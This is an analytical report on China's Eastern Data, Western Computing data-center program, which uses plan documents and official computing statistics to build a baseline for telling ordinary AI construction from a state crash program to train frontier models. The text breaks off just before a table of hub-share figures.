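# China's Eastern Data, Western Computing program as a baseline for spotting frontier AI training sites

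## What the program is and what analysts want to know

Eastern Data, Western Computing (*dongshu xisuan*) is a national plan that steers data center construction in China into eight regions, which officials call hubs. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's top economic planner, launched it in February 2022 with the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Energy Administration. Four of the hubs surround large urban areas: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei in the north, Chengdu-Chongqing in the southwest, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area, which takes in Guangzhou and Hong Kong. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, less developed regions with spare land and energy. Within the hubs, planners marked out ten smaller zones, called clusters, for the data centers. The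 rationale is that much computing can tolerate delays, ranging from milliseconds to hours, and can therefore be done wherever electricity is cheap.

When the program began, most Chinese data centers were in the east, where land and energy were running short, according to an interview with NDRC official Sun Wei on the government website gov.cn. *China embarks on big data's journey to the west* (Wang, 2022) quotes a manager at the telecom operator China Mobile who said electricity made up more than half of a data center's total cost. Power was much cheaper in the west, and the cold air provided some of the cooling for free. Some companies had built there for these reasons years earlier. In 2015, China Unicom, another large operator, built a data center park on the grassland south of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. By 2022, the park held 10,000 racks and had more than 100 tenants, including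 banks, insurers, cloud companies and government departments.

### What a data center holds

A data center is a building full of servers, which are computers that store data and run programs. The servers sit in tall cabinets called racks, and switches and cables connect them to one another and to outside networks. The rest of the site is mostly electrical and cooling equipment, plus backup generators that usually burn diesel.

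Storage needs disks and a modest number of ordinary processors. A backup copy can arrive a minute late, or overnight, without causing problems. Ordinary cloud service, meaning websites, databases and business software, runs on the same kind of processors, but delays matter more. A card payment needs an immediate response, though a payroll run can wait until morning.

AI work mostly needs specialized chips, such as graphics processors (GPUs), that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once and run hot. Racks outside AI commonly draw about 10 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI. One current Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioners can cool a 10-kilowatt rack, but the Nvidia rack needs liquid piped to its chips and large cooling machines outdoors. Operators can also spread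 AI servers thinly across air-cooled racks, so modest power draw per rack does not rule out AI.

The same chips can train an AI model or run one. During training, they work through enormous amounts of data over weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A company can run many copies of a model on small groups of chips that work independently of each other. Training one of the most capable models of the day uses tens or hundreds of thousands of connected chips that must keep exchanging results, so a slow link anywhere can delay the rest.

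AI workloads can therefore usually tolerate more delay between the user and the data center than between chips. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so covering the roughly 1,500 kilometers from Guizhou to Shanghai takes about 7.5 milliseconds each way, and a little more on real routes. Epoch AI estimates that a model needs on the order of ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, so the added delay hardly matters except in uses such as self-driving cars or video games. In training, no customer is waiting for a response, but even short delays between chips add up, which is why developers have normally kept a training run within one site.

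Under the plan, the western hubs suit storage, overnight business computing, chatbots and frontier training alike, so analysts can't tell from location alone which of these a new data center in Ningxia is for.

### Units

China measures data-center size in standard racks. One standard rack represents a nominal 2.5 kilowatts of equipment, regardless of the physical cabinet, so 10,000 standard racks equal 25 megawatts and a single 100-kilowatt AI cabinet counts as 40. A Chinese research official quoted by Wang said that a center with more than 10,000 standard racks uses at least 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. That minimum averages about 11 megawatts over the year, less than half the nominal 25 megawatts.

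IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment alone, without cooling and losses. Dividing a site's total power by its IT power gives the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.4 for AI data centers at peak load, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power draws 140 from the grid. The GPUs get only about 57 of those 140 megawatts, because processors, switches and other parts of the servers also use power. Epoch AI has more recently put total power at 20 to 50 percent above IT power, so an analyst who knows only that a site draws 140 megawatts can estimate its IT power at between 93 and 117 megawatts.

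FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, measures calculating speed. A petaflops is a million billion operations a second, and an exaflops is a thousand times that. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about one petaflops at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips run faster at lower precision, and some authors quote the faster speed. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the same chip at four petaflops. A total in exaflops that doesn't state the precision can therefore mislead by a factor of four or more.

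Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 older Nvidia chips, each with about 0.3 petaflops, or about 7,500 H100-equivalents in total. To train Grok 4, a 2025 model, xAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents and 500 trillion trillion operations. At peak speed that run would have taken 58 days, but real runs take longer because chips never hold their peak. A total in H100-equivalents doesn't show whether the chips work together, so 100,000 H100-equivalents could be spread across fifty buildings with fifty owners and not be a training site.

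### Why foreign analysts watch Chinese construction

Governments outside China, especially the United States, want early warning of a state crash program, meaning a government-directed effort to concentrate chips, power and staff on reaching advanced AI quickly. The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defense law, orders the Pentagon to set up a committee whose duties include assessing any pursuit of AGI by adversaries. The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027.

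So far, ideas about what such a program might look like come from scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with long ties to the U.S. government. Participants received fictional intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They found they first had to judge whether the technical claims behind that timetable were credible.

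Other authors see something similar in the existing buildout. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such matters, and SCSP, an American policy group, describes it as part of "a state-directed campaign" to dominate AI. At CSIS, Barath Harithas expects China to gather its chips into very large clusters so that at least one Chinese laboratory can keep up with American ones. He suggests that it might hide them at energy-hungry sites such as aluminum smelters, where the load would look normal. He also treats the national computing network, whose backbone is the hubs, as China's most ambitious effort to centralize computing. That last claim is weak given his own argument that national totals matter less than how much computing one laboratory can concentrate, because a plan that spreads many operators' buildings over eight hubs does not by itself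 concentrate computing.

Another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is more skeptical. According to its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one. The report still urges Washington to develop a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI, a recommendation that people who disagree about Chinese intentions can share.

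### Three questions

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one.

*Is the building for AI chips?* Power per rack, cooling equipment and chip purchases are better guides than size, since a very large data center can hold only disks and ordinary servers.

Analysts want to know whether a site's chips train a frontier model. A hall of AI chips may instead be used to answer chatbot requests, or its owner may rent it out in small lots. Epoch AI says outsiders often can't be sure who uses the computing power in a finished data center. The size of the largest sites is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record IT power of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a record-size site falls to about a fifth of the record within two years, so a building large enough to cause alarm when construction began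 can be unremarkable by the time it is full.

*Is the state directing the work as a crash program?* Government involvement is poor evidence of one because it is so common in ordinary data center projects. Four central agencies launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, and state-owned operators run data centers under it, including ones that store insurance records. A private company could also train a frontier model in Inner Mongolia with no state help beyond a low power price. Better evidence would be officials taking chips away from other users, or giving one laboratory most of the chip supply and a deadline.

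A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. For example, Strider and SCSP may well be right that the state directs much of the construction, but that would not show whether anyone trains a frontier model in the resulting buildings.

### The baseline

To recognize unusual construction, analysts need a baseline, which is the construction they would expect if China had no crash program, meaning a special state effort to train frontier AI. The baseline covers everything Eastern Data, Western Computing calls for and everything companies would build for commercial reasons, including AI data centers. A new building is evidence of a crash program only to the extent that it is more likely with such a program than without one. If developers would have put up the same building in the same cluster anyway, it is not evidence of a crash program.

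China had 5.2 million standard racks in use in 2021. In the year the program launched, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, expected that number to grow around 20 percent a year through 2025. That would add about a million racks in the first year, or 2.6 gigawatts of nominal IT power. The institute made this forecast months before ChatGPT appeared. An official at an NDRC research center thought that same year that the program might draw in up to 400 billion yuan (about $60 billion) of extra investment a year.

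RAND's hypothetical program is large but of the same order as these numbers. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an American AI data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. If Chinese costs were similar, $200 billion would buy a little under 7 gigawatts, and that much new building in a single year should stand out. A program a tenth of that size would add less than 0.7 gigawatts, well within a normal year's growth. The 12-month deadline makes detection harder still. The American sites that Epoch AI tracks take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, so planners would probably take over existing buildings to save time. There would then be little new construction to see, and analysts would have to look for signs in the chips and tenants.

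A baseline guards against two errors. The first is a false alarm, in which analysts mistake ordinary construction for a crash program. False alarms can do harm because governments respond to what they believe about their rivals. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* that the United States fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of its commissioners, told Reuters in a story carried by ThePrint that "China is racing towards AGI". If beliefs like this rest on misread construction, a government's response may start a race that did not exist.

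Some suspicions are hard to test against any baseline. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, proposes that a large military complex near the capital could conceal an AI data center. He acknowledges that he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that a government committed to a covert program would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but it means the lack of evidence counts very little against the idea, and the same could be said of any closed site in China.

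The opposite error is a missed signal, which means mistaking a real effort for routine activity. American officials said they were surprised by what the Chinese company DeepSeek had achieved, although Chinese media had been profiling the startup and its pursuit of AGI since 2023, according to The Cipher Brief. A better count of racks in Guizhou would probably not have helped, because the clues the article lists were a stated goal, an address in Beijing's technology district and an office of 1,950 square meters.

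## What the plan documents ordered

Companies were building data centers in western China a decade before Beijing had a national plan for them. *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (Stokols, 2025) traces the program to Guizhou, which was one of China's poorest provinces and had cool weather and plenty of hydropower. In 2011 Li Zhanshu, a provincial leader who later became Xi Jinping's chief of staff, proposed a development zone there called Gui'an New Area, which the central government approved in early 2014. Guizhou's officials offered data center companies five-year tax exemptions and went to Beijing's technology district to recruit them. Tencent, Huawei and the three state telecom operators came. The newsletter sinocities reports in *How is China's "Eastern Data Western Compute" (东数西算) developing?* that Apple moved most of its Chinese users' data to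 Gui'an in 2018, after a new law required foreign technology companies to keep such data in China.

Hohhot developed similarly. China Telecom began work on a data center south of the city in 2011, and in 2016 the government of Inner Mongolia adopted a big data strategy meant to repeat Guizhou's success. Alibaba built data centers near Zhangjiakou, northwest of Beijing, also in 2016.

Places such as Gui'an would probably have kept growing without a national program. But sinocities found that the clusters in Qingyang, Gansu, and Zhongwei, Ningxia, developed only after the national plan appeared. A new data center in Qingyang therefore owes more to policy than one in Gui'an, which can be explained mostly by commerce.

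### Eight hubs and ten clusters

In December 2020, the NDRC and three other central departments issued guidance on linking the country's big data centers into one system. *Norms to spur big data collaborations* (Ouyang, 2020) described the guidance as part of a drive to build "new infrastructure" and revive the economy. In May 2021, the four agencies behind the program issued the detailed orders in *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021), an implementation plan for computing hubs. On February 16, 2022, the NDRC announced that it had approved plans for four of the hubs (Fan, 2022, *Four national computing hubs set to foster growth*), and the program formally began.

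The agencies divided the work by how long users can wait. They gave the four western hubs background processing, offline analysis and backup storage for the whole country. The four urban hubs got work that needs a fast network, such as telemedicine and the control of factory equipment, though China Daily (2022) noted that their data centers were to move gradually out of the big cities. Elsewhere, provinces were to build data centers at moderate scale for local needs. The agencies kept the option of adding hubs later.

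At the start, a hub that crossed provincial or city boundaries could have at most two clusters, and a hub within one province or region could have one, which resulted in ten clusters in total.

| Hub | Cluster | Where it is | Assigned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Northwest of Beijing | Fast response |
| Yangtze River Delta | Delta demonstration zone | West of Shanghai | Fast response |
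| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu | Near Nanjing | Fast response |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | North of Guangzhou | Fast response |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu | Southern edge of Chengdu | Fast response |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Chongqing | Chongqing | Fast response |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Near Hohhot | Background work, analysis, backup |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Outside Guiyang | Background work, analysis, backup |
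| Gansu | Qingyang | Northwest of Xi'an | Background work, analysis, backup |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Western Ningxia | Background work, analysis, backup |

A cluster can extend beyond the place it is named after. The Horinger cluster also includes a data park in Jining, a district of Ulanqab more than 100 kilometers east of Hohhot, according to the Inner Mongolia government office's local rules for the industry, *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024). An analyst who assumed the cluster covered only the area around Horinger could mistake a large building in the Jining park for one outside the program.

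The 2021 plan barely mentions AI. The only AI task it lists is inference, which the agencies grouped with video calls and securities trading as work that needs a quick response. They did not mention model training, though by their own test of response time it belongs in the west.

### The rules for builders

*Delay.* The 2021 plan limited one-way delay to 20 milliseconds for data centers in the clusters and 10 milliseconds for those inside cities. (sinocities presents these as separate limits for remote and urban hubs, but the 20-millisecond limit applies to clusters in both kinds of hub.) Light travels about 4,000 kilometers through fiber in 20 milliseconds. Real networks are slower, and in 2023 the government set a target of at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum delay on direct links among the clusters. At that ratio, a signal covers about 2,700 kilometers in 20 milliseconds and takes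 about 11 milliseconds to get from Guizhou to Shanghai. A company can run a chatbot for Shanghai customers from Gui'an without breaking the delay rule, so the division of labor between east and west is an official preference rather than a consequence of distance.

In July 2024, the agencies tightened the energy rules with the *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), an action plan for greener data centers. By the end of 2025, new large data centers were to have a PUE of 1.25 or less, and those in the hubs 1.2 or less. A hub site that met this limit and drew 140 megawatts would have about 117 megawatts for IT equipment, compared with 100 at the PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for peak load. The two ratios aren't fully comparable, because cooling takes more power on a hot afternoon than it does on average over a year.

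Chinese officials have recommended liquid cooling and densely packed equipment since 2021 to save energy. Outdoor cooling machines at a western site are therefore weaker evidence of AI chips than they would be in a country without such advice. They are still some evidence, because an operator with 10-kilowatt racks can usually cool them with air.

An official glossary, *名词解释*, defines rack occupancy as the number of racks in use divided by the total. Western China had too many empty racks. In an interview for *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (Yang and He 2022), Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, said that filling them was one of the program's original purposes. In 2023 ministries called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where occupancy was under 50 percent. The 2024 action plan went further, saying that a city should "in principle" plan no new clusters or large data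 centers if it has had data centers running for more than a year and fills less than half of its racks. The national target for the end of 2025 was only 60 percent.

New data centers in the hubs were to get more than 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025. Qi reports in *推动算力电力协同 提升数据中心绿电使用比例* that the NDRC and other central departments have since called for a still higher share. Operators can comply by connecting directly to a wind or solar farm or by buying certificates, as Bloomberg reported in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). A compliant site may therefore sit beside a solar farm, or it may take ordinary grid power and hold certificates, which satellite images cannot show.

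The 2024 action plan made the program's map what officials called a "rigid constraint", under which new large data centers should go first to the hub clusters. The hubs were to receive at least 60 percent of China's new computing capacity. SCMP's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* gives a stricter target, with the hubs contributing most of the country's total. Under either target, a good deal of lawful construction will happen outside the hubs.

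Under Inner Mongolia's version of the constraint, data centers of 3,000 standard racks or more should in principle go inside the Horinger cluster, and projects elsewhere lose access to the region's support policies. Three thousand standard racks draw 7.5 megawatts, as much as 75 AI cabinets of 100 kilowatts each, so nearly any serious AI data center meets the threshold. A developer that can do without the support could still build elsewhere.

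*National approval.* Large projects must now get national approval before construction begins, a step meant to prevent speculative and duplicate investment, according to the energy research group BloombergNEF. This is the newest rule and the hardest to use, because Bloomberg's September 2026 account doesn't give an issuing body, starting date or size threshold. Without a date and a threshold, an analyst can't tell whether a building with no approval record is suspicious or was too small or too old to need approval.

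Even a complete list of approvals would be more useful for locating large data centers than for judging the government's intent. Central officials would have reviewed every large project on the list, including the storage halls, so their approval of an AI data center would be weak evidence of a crash program.

### The move toward AI

The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) was the first of these documents to give the western hubs an AI role. The industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies issued it in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared. The plan called for more than 300 exaflops of national computing capacity by 2025, up from 197 in 2022, with intelligent computing supplying 35 percent of the new total. Officials were to concentrate intelligent computing centers in the western hubs and in areas with an established AI industry.

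Thirty-five percent of 300 exaflops is 105 exaflops. If officials counted at 16-bit precision, that is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly what xAI used to train Grok 4. This was the minimum target for all of China, covering every company, university and city that owned AI chips.

In December 2023 the NDRC, the new National Data Administration and three other authorities issued further implementation opinions, known by their number, 1779. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) gives their aim as a preliminary nationwide infrastructure system by the end of 2025. SCMP reports that they include the targets for the hubs' share of computing and for 80 percent green power. A data administration official said in Huanqiu's *促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* that the hubs were to hold general-purpose computing, intelligent computing and supercomputing at scale, so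 the western hubs were no longer assigned only background work and backup.

However, "intelligent computing" includes more than training. The official glossary defines an intelligent computing center by its chips and lists model development, training and inference among its uses. When officials order more intelligent computing in Gansu, an operator can comply by renting chips to companies that run finished models, without training any.

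One provision in the 2024 action plan comes closer to what a state AI effort might need. It ordered local governments to speed up energy reviews for intelligent computing centers in a separate national layout for AI, supply them with more green power and guarantee their energy needs. The plan does not list these centers. Faster reviews and reliable power are also common forms of industrial support in China, and fall well short of giving one laboratory most of the chip supply. The provision is still a better lead than the hub map because it covers AI projects that the central government itself selected.

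Local incentives grew too. By 2024, Inner Mongolia had publicly promised an allotment of renewable generating capacity to any intelligent computing center that cost at least 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) and exceeded 10,000 petaflops. At 16-bit precision, that is the computing power of 10,000 H100s, somewhat more than OpenAI probably used for GPT-4.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for advancing the program further, according to *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026) on the Hunan provincial government's website. The Communist Party's proposals for that plan, which Huanqiu quoted, favored building new infrastructure "moderately ahead" of demand, so half-empty buildings are a likely result of following policy.

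In August 2026 the industry ministry named 17 provinces and cities as regional nodes in a second network, which is for connecting and trading computing capacity. These nodes are easy to confuse with the program's hubs. Shaanxi is now a node, but it did not become a ninth hub, as Zhang Jing (2026) explained in *陕西拿下“算力新牌照”*. A node mainly runs a platform through which customers can find and use existing capacity.

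### Chongqing's plan

Chongqing, a city in one of the urban hubs, is the clearest recent example of the move toward AI. On June 15, 2026, its municipal government issued *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan for combining computing with new energy. The city reported 30,000 petaflops of schedulable intelligent computing in 2025 and set targets of 50,000 for 2026 and 100,000 for 2027. The 2027 target is 100 exaflops, nearly as much as the national 2025 target for intelligent computing, if both use the same precision.

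Chongqing wants its companies to help build a computing base in Xinjiang, with chip clusters of about 10,000 cards (a card usually carries one AI chip). According to a state television item by Zhang Yuexin (2026), *视频丨算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长*, data from Chongqing already travels 2,000 kilometers to Xinjiang, where large models are trained using wind and solar power, and the results go back to the city's industries.

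Xinjiang is not one of the eight hubs, but telecom operators, cloud companies and technology firms have moved into the city of Hami there in little more than a year, Xinhua reported in *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026). In 2026, a remote AI site outside the official map may be a municipal project with a published target, even though it might look suspicious to someone who had read only the 2021 plan.

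The 100,000 figure is less dramatic than it looks, because a draft that Chongqing's big data bureau published for comment defined it as all the intelligent computing that the city's hub schedules centrally. The final plan also sets targets of ten computing operators and 10,000 business users by 2027. Officials call the Xinjiang chip clusters "token factories", after the small units of text in which AI companies measure and sell a model's output. The phrase suggests inference for paying customers, but the plan also provides for training industry models and for a 10,000-card chip cluster that uses Chinese chips, networks and training software.

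An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and on Epoch AI's figures GPUs receive about 57 percent of a data center's IT power. Ten thousand H100s would therefore need about 12 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 4,900 standard racks. A chip cluster of that size could train a respectable model, but Grok 4 took about ten times as many H100-equivalents, and many Chinese chips are slower than an H100. One of Chongqing's chip clusters alone would therefore fall far short of a frontier training site.

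### What an observer should expect to see

If officials and developers followed all of these instructions and no crash program existed, most large new data centers would be in the ten clusters, with a substantial minority outside them. State telecom operators would own many of the buildings. The western sites would have efficient cooling, some nearby wind and solar farms, and new fiber lines to other clusters and to the east. New data centers would sometimes be built near halls with empty racks.

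Buildings planned in 2021 and 2022 would mainly hold disks and ordinary servers. From 2024 onward, a growing share of buildings would hold AI chips, including clusters of around 10,000 cards in places that officials had originally reserved for backup. A shift from storage to AI in Gansu is therefore an expected result of the 2023 orders and would not by itself suggest that Beijing had secretly changed course.

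Total planned power is also a poor guide, because it doesn't show whether a building can hold AI training chips. In March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the small city of Qingyang in Gansu set a target of 150,000 new standard racks by the end of 2023, according to Yang and He. That is 375 megawatts of nominal IT power. By the same arithmetic as for Chongqing, 100,000 H100s need about 123 megawatts, so Qingyang planned enough power for three Grok 4-sized groups of chips. Most of the space would have needed new cooling and wiring before it could hold them.

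None of these documents calls for a single site with 100,000 AI chips working together. The clusters they describe are in the 10,000-card class, and Chongqing's larger total is a pool rather than a single cluster. A 100,000-chip site would therefore go beyond the written orders, and an analyst would have to ask whether it was built for commercial reasons. That may well be the case, since Bloomberg reports that the AI companies DeepSeek and Z.AI are building data centers of a gigawatt or more in the area around Ulanqab.

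### Where the documents run out

Officials who set a target commit to pursuing it, but they may not meet it. Qingyang was supposed to have 150,000 racks by the end of 2023, yet in March 2025 Stokols still described the Gansu and Ningxia hubs as relatively undeveloped and doubted that they could attract much investment beyond the state telecom operators. Local governments had good reason to announce large numbers, because hub status brings investment and help with energy quotas. An analyst who counted Qingyang's target as finished construction would set the baseline too high and could then dismiss a real surge as ordinary growth.

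Targets also change, as when Chongqing lowered its 2027 target from 110,000 petaflops in the draft to 100,000 in the final plan. Many of the siting rules include the phrase "in principle", which allows exceptions that may never be published.

Officials would not list a secret program in a municipal plan, so its absence from these documents doesn't show whether it exists. The documents are more useful for ruling out bad evidence of such a program, because they contain ordinary explanations for hub status, central approval, green power and liquid cooling.

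A company could also train a frontier model while complying with all the published technical rules. It could connect 100,000 AI chips in Zhongwei, keep the PUE at 1.2, buy renewable certificates and fill every rack. Training can tolerate delay, the government chose the region for such work, and officials would count the building as intelligent computing.

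## What official statistics measure

The National Data Administration's yearly count is the main official source on what operators have actually built, whereas the plan documents record what officials ordered. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, China had 13.73 million standard racks in use, 1.59 million petaflops of intelligent computing and 42 large AI chip clusters. Huanqiu, citing the same count, reports that the clusters are in the 10,000-card class and that the petaflops are at 16-bit precision.

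### Racks and power

At 2.5 kilowatts each, 13.73 million standard racks have 34.3 gigawatts of nominal IT power. The research institute CAICT also uses the 2.5-kilowatt rate in its data center white paper, *数据中心白皮书（2022 年）* (2022).

When the program began, CAICT forecast growth of about 20 percent a year, which would have produced 10.8 million racks by the end of 2025. The actual figure is nearly 3 million higher, a surplus of 7.4 gigawatts. RAND's hypothetical $200 billion crash program would buy a little under 7 gigawatts, so an analyst using the 2022 forecast as a baseline would have seen a surplus large enough to include the entire program. Commercial demand for AI after ChatGPT is a more likely explanation, and the surplus built up over four years rather than one.

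"In use" probably refers to the data center, not the individual rack, so the 13.73 million racks would include empty ones in buildings that have opened. The industry ministry put the utilization of computing facilities at 71.4 percent in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). If the ministry followed the official glossary, that percentage is rack occupancy, and around 9.8 million racks, with 24.5 gigawatts of nominal power, would hold equipment.

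Rack counts are especially misleading when a writer means physical cabinets rather than standard racks. Sun (2026) reports that a project under construction in Qingyang will have more than 8,800 high-density racks and 108,000 petaflops. If those were standard racks, their total capacity would be 22 megawatts. But 108,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision equals the output of about 108,000 H100s, which need some 133 megawatts of IT power, or 15 kilowatts per cabinet. The project's capacity is therefore closer to that of 53,000 standard racks, and an analyst who treated the 8,800 cabinets as standard racks would underestimate its power sixfold.

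### Petaflops and chips

An H100 does about one petaflops at 16-bit precision, so the official count of 1.59 million petaflops is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If the count were at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 runs twice as fast, it would be about 0.8 million H100-equivalents. At the four petaflops CSIS lists for the chip, it would be about 0.4 million.

Huawei's new system of 1,024 connected Ascend 950 chips does one exaflops at 8-bit precision and two at 4-bit, according to *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026). If its speed halves again at 16-bit, the same hardware would add half an exaflops to the official count, or about 500 H100-equivalents.

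The number of physical chips depends on their age and type. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, lists chip counts in both units and H100-equivalents, which gives a conversion rate for each model. The table shows how many chips of one type it would take to reach the national total.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips needed for 1.59 million petaflops |
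|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1.6 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 2.1 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 4.7 million |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 5.0 million |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 10.6 million |

ChinaTalk compares chips at 8-bit precision, but this makes little difference to the rates because most chips speed up by about the same factor when precision falls. The A100, for example, counts as 0.32 of an H100 in ChinaTalk's figures and about 0.3 in Epoch AI's 16-bit figures.

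All these rates are for peak speed. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always perform as their makers claim. It also says the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models because of its high memory bandwidth. A large stock of H20s would therefore look small in H100-equivalents but still serve many chatbot users.

The 42 chip clusters are harder to interpret because the count doesn't show how many cards each has or which chips they use. Ten thousand H20s amount to only 1,500 H100-equivalents. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Sugon exhibited a system for 100,000 domestic cards in Shanghai in July 2026. A trade-fair exhibit doesn't prove that any customer has 100,000 cards running, but a cluster that size would still add only one to the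 count. If all 42 had exactly 10,000 cards, their 420,000 cards would make up 26 percent of national intelligent computing if every card were an H100, and 9 percent if every card were an Ascend 910B.

In its 2025 report on AI infrastructure, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告 (2025 年)*, CAICT explained why Chinese officials care about the 10,000-card threshold. It judged that training a large general model from scratch requires a 10,000-card center with exaflops of computing. Smaller models and inference need only a few hundred petaflops.

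The industry ministry's new five-year plan for the sector, published in September 2026, calls for clusters of 10,000 to more than 100,000 GPUs, according to People's Daily Online's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026). The program's earlier documents and Chongqing's plan went no higher than the 10,000-GPU class. A site with 100,000 GPUs now fits published policy, so size alone no longer distinguishes it from the baseline.

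The same plan sets a target of 9,800 exaflops of intelligent computing for 2030, about six times the total at the end of 2025. Meeting it would require adding an average of about 1,640 exaflops a year, sixteen times the capacity xAI used to train Grok 4.

### A change of unit

Comparing these totals with older ones can make a change of unit look like a surge in construction. Huanqiu reported that China had 280 exaflops of computing capacity in total at the end of 2024, including 90 exaflops of intelligent computing. By August 2025, the head of the National Data Administration had announced 780 exaflops of intelligent computing, according to China Daily (2025). If both intelligent computing figures used the same unit, China's AI capacity would have grown almost ninefold in little more than half a year.

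Most of that growth comes from a change of unit. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives the 280 exaflops at 32-bit precision, at which chips run more slowly than at 16-bit. Xinhua (2026) reported that the industry ministry's 16-bit total rose 177 percent in the year to June 2026, which implies about 789 exaflops in June 2025, close to the figure announced that August. If capacity had grown at the same rate in the first half of 2025, the total at the end of 2024 would have been about 470 exaflops at 16-bit precision, five times the published 90. The change of unit would then account for a factor of about five, and new chips for a factor of less than two.

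The national target for 2025 needs the same correction. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the 300 exaflops as a 32-bit figure. The 105 exaflops of intelligent computing within it would then equal roughly half a million H100s, instead of the 105,000 that a 16-bit reading suggests. Chongqing's 2027 target of 100 exaflops looks close to the national 105, but it is only about a fifth as large if Chongqing counts at 16-bit precision.

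### Hohhot, Guizhou and the hub share

Hohhot, the city beside the Horinger cluster, has more than 125,000 petaflops of computing, 96 percent of it intelligent, according to Lian (2026). Guizhou passed 150,000 petaflops in 2025, over 90 percent of it intelligent, China Daily (2026) reported. At 16-bit precision, the intelligent share is equivalent to about 120,000 H100s in Hohhot and 135,000 in Guizhou.

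The two local totals have no stated precision, but they are unlikely to be 32-bit. If they were, multiplying them by five to compare them with the national total would give the two places about 80 percent of the country's intelligent computing. The remaining 20 percent or so seems too small, because People's Daily Online lists Hebei, Jiangsu, Guangdong, Shanghai and Beijing among the leading regions for computing capacity.

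Hohhot's total is slightly larger than what xAI used for Grok 4, but the city's chips are not all in one place or under one owner. Lian describes several separate 10,000-card clusters, including one belonging to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, as well as clusters built with Huawei and Enflame hardware. The city aims to exceed 400,000 petaflops by the end of 2026 and has planned 90 information technology projects worth 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) for that year. This one hub city therefore plans to add 275,000 petaflops in about a year, and an analyst who didn't know of the target could find the resulting construction alarming.

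The 96 percent figure is also easy to misread because it is a share of petaflops, not of buildings or electricity. MIIT's 2023 plan equated one exaflops with 500,000 ordinary server processors, while about 1,000 H100s reach one exaflops at 16-bit precision. The two rates probably differ in precision, but that could not explain a 500-to-1 gap. At the ministry's rate, the remaining 4 percent of Hohhot's computing could represent 2.5 million server processors. At a modest 100 watts each, they would draw 250 megawatts, compared with about 148 megawatts of IT power for 120,000 H100s. Most of the data center space in Hohhot could therefore still hold ordinary servers and disks.

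Officials have also published totals or percentages for the eight hubs combined. The figures below come from China Daily's August 2025 report, CGTN (2026) for March 2026 and Internet Info Agency (2026) for June. The end-of-2025 figure is an estimate based on the figures for the dates on either side.

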